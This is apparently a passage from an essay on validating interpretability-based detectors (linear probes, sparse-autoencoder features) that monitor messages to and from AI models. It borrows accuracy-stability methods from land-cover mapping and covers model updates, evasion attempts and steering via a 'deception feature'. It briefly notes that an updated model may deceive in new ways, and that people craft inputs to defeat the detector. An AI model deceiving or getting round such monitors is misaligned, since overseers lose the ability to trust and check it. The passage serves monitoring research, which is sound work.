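A new version of a model produces different internal activity, so a detector's accuracy may change even if the messages don't. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base models and their fully trained versions. The probes lost little accuracy on the text itself but transferred only partially at the position where the model forms its answer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites a comparison in which autoencoder features from base models remained relevant in the chat versions but fired in different patterns. These results don't justify assuming either that a detector will keep working after an update or that it will fail.

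Some methods are meant to make probes more portable. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) mapped probes from one model to another using unlabelled text and found that simple probes based on class averages transferred best. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) kept its probes unchanged while fine-tuning the underlying models. Probes that describe each input relative to a shared set of anchor examples held up better than standard ones.

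The old threshold can fail after an update even if the AUC is still good. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking of inputs and the AUC stay the same, but more inputs cross the threshold. If the scores of harmless messages follow a normal distribution, a rise of half a standard deviation increases the false positive rate from 1% to 3.4%.

Mappers have a procedure for annual maps. Tsendbazar, Herold and colleagues (2021), in *Towards operational validation of annual global land cover maps*, proposed a stability index for each accuracy:

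stability index = |new accuracy − old accuracy| / old accuracy × 100%.

If recall falls from 80% to 68%, the index is 15%. For a global map covering 2015 to 2019, the validation team rechecked a random 10% of the reference sites each year, along with sites where an algorithm had detected possible change. The random checks can reveal changes that the algorithm missed. The team also added 6,720 sites in areas of possible change, and recommends rechecking every site after about five years. Overall accuracy stayed near 80%, which did not show that herbaceous wetland was the least stable class.

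For a detector that reads users' messages, the team can run the new model on the old labelled sample. The labels remain valid because the messages haven't changed, and each message keeps its original sampling weight. The team should then label extra messages on which the old and new detectors disagree, much as the mappers added sites in areas of possible change.

On a fixed set of messages, the stability index for recall is easier to estimate than recall itself. Recall is the number of hits divided by the number of messages that contain the concept. That total is the same for both versions, so it cancels:

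stability index for recall = |new hits − old hits| / old hits × 100%.

If the old detector caught 820 weapons requests and the new one catches 738, the index is 10%, whether the service received 1,000 weapons requests or 5,000. The team needs to label only the flagged messages to calculate it. Estimating recall from separate samples would be much noisier. If each sample gives a recall of about 75% with a standard error of 5 points, sampling error alone can produce an index of up to 18%.

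The shortcut fails if the concept is in the model's own answers. A new model produces new answers, which need new labels, and it may deceive in new ways. The old sample then provides little information about recall on the new model, so the team has to draw and label a new sample.

### Where a feature differs from a map

A map covers a fixed territory, and every pixel exists when the mapper draws the sample. A detector has to work on messages that people haven't written yet, and some of those people may be trying to avoid detection. Its accuracy on new inputs can be hard to predict. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) trained probes to tell whether a question is answerable, repeating the training ten times on different splits of the data. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets varied strongly between runs, apparently because of minor differences in the training examples.

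The team should report a detector's accuracy with the dates of the traffic it describes, and should keep drawing small random samples after release. These samples can show when the mix of inputs has changed, but if the concept is rare, they will seldom include a case the detector missed. The team also needs new attacks written by people trying to defeat the detector. The share of these attacks that the detector catches doesn't estimate its recall on future traffic, but each attack it misses reveals a kind of input that the published recall may not cover.

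Activation is also graded. Some land-cover maps are graded too, such as those showing the percentage of each pixel covered by trees, and mappers can check those percentages against sharper images. Most features have no equivalent measurement, since an activation of 6 doesn't mean that a message is 60% deceptive. A team can use the ordinary error matrix once it has set a threshold, but a reader who weighs false alarms and misses differently may want another threshold. A feature report should therefore give the number of inputs in each activation band and the share of them that contain the concept, as in the weapons example. To claim that activation measures how severe a case is, a team needs labels that grade severity.

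The largest difference is that people often want to use a feature to change the model's behaviour, and good detection doesn't show that the model uses the feature. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Google's Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 when completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a standard selection method ranked first barely changed that probability. It rose to 0.403 when the feature ranked 23rd was switched off.

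Collecting more ordinary prompts can't solve the problem. They show how the model responds to combinations of internal activity that occur naturally, but switching off a feature can create a combination that never occurs naturally. Two models could agree on every observed prompt and still respond differently when the feature is switched off. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the probability of an answer. Among cases with a measurable effect, predictions from a probe had the right direction in only 17–35%, while predictions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in its activity, were right in 91–97%.

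This difference matters if a team wants to suppress deception by switching off a "deception feature", or to explain an answer by pointing to one. The team should then switch the feature off on prompts it didn't use to select the feature, measure how the model's answers change, and report that result separately from precision and recall. The difference doesn't matter for an alarm, which only has to respond when the concept is present.
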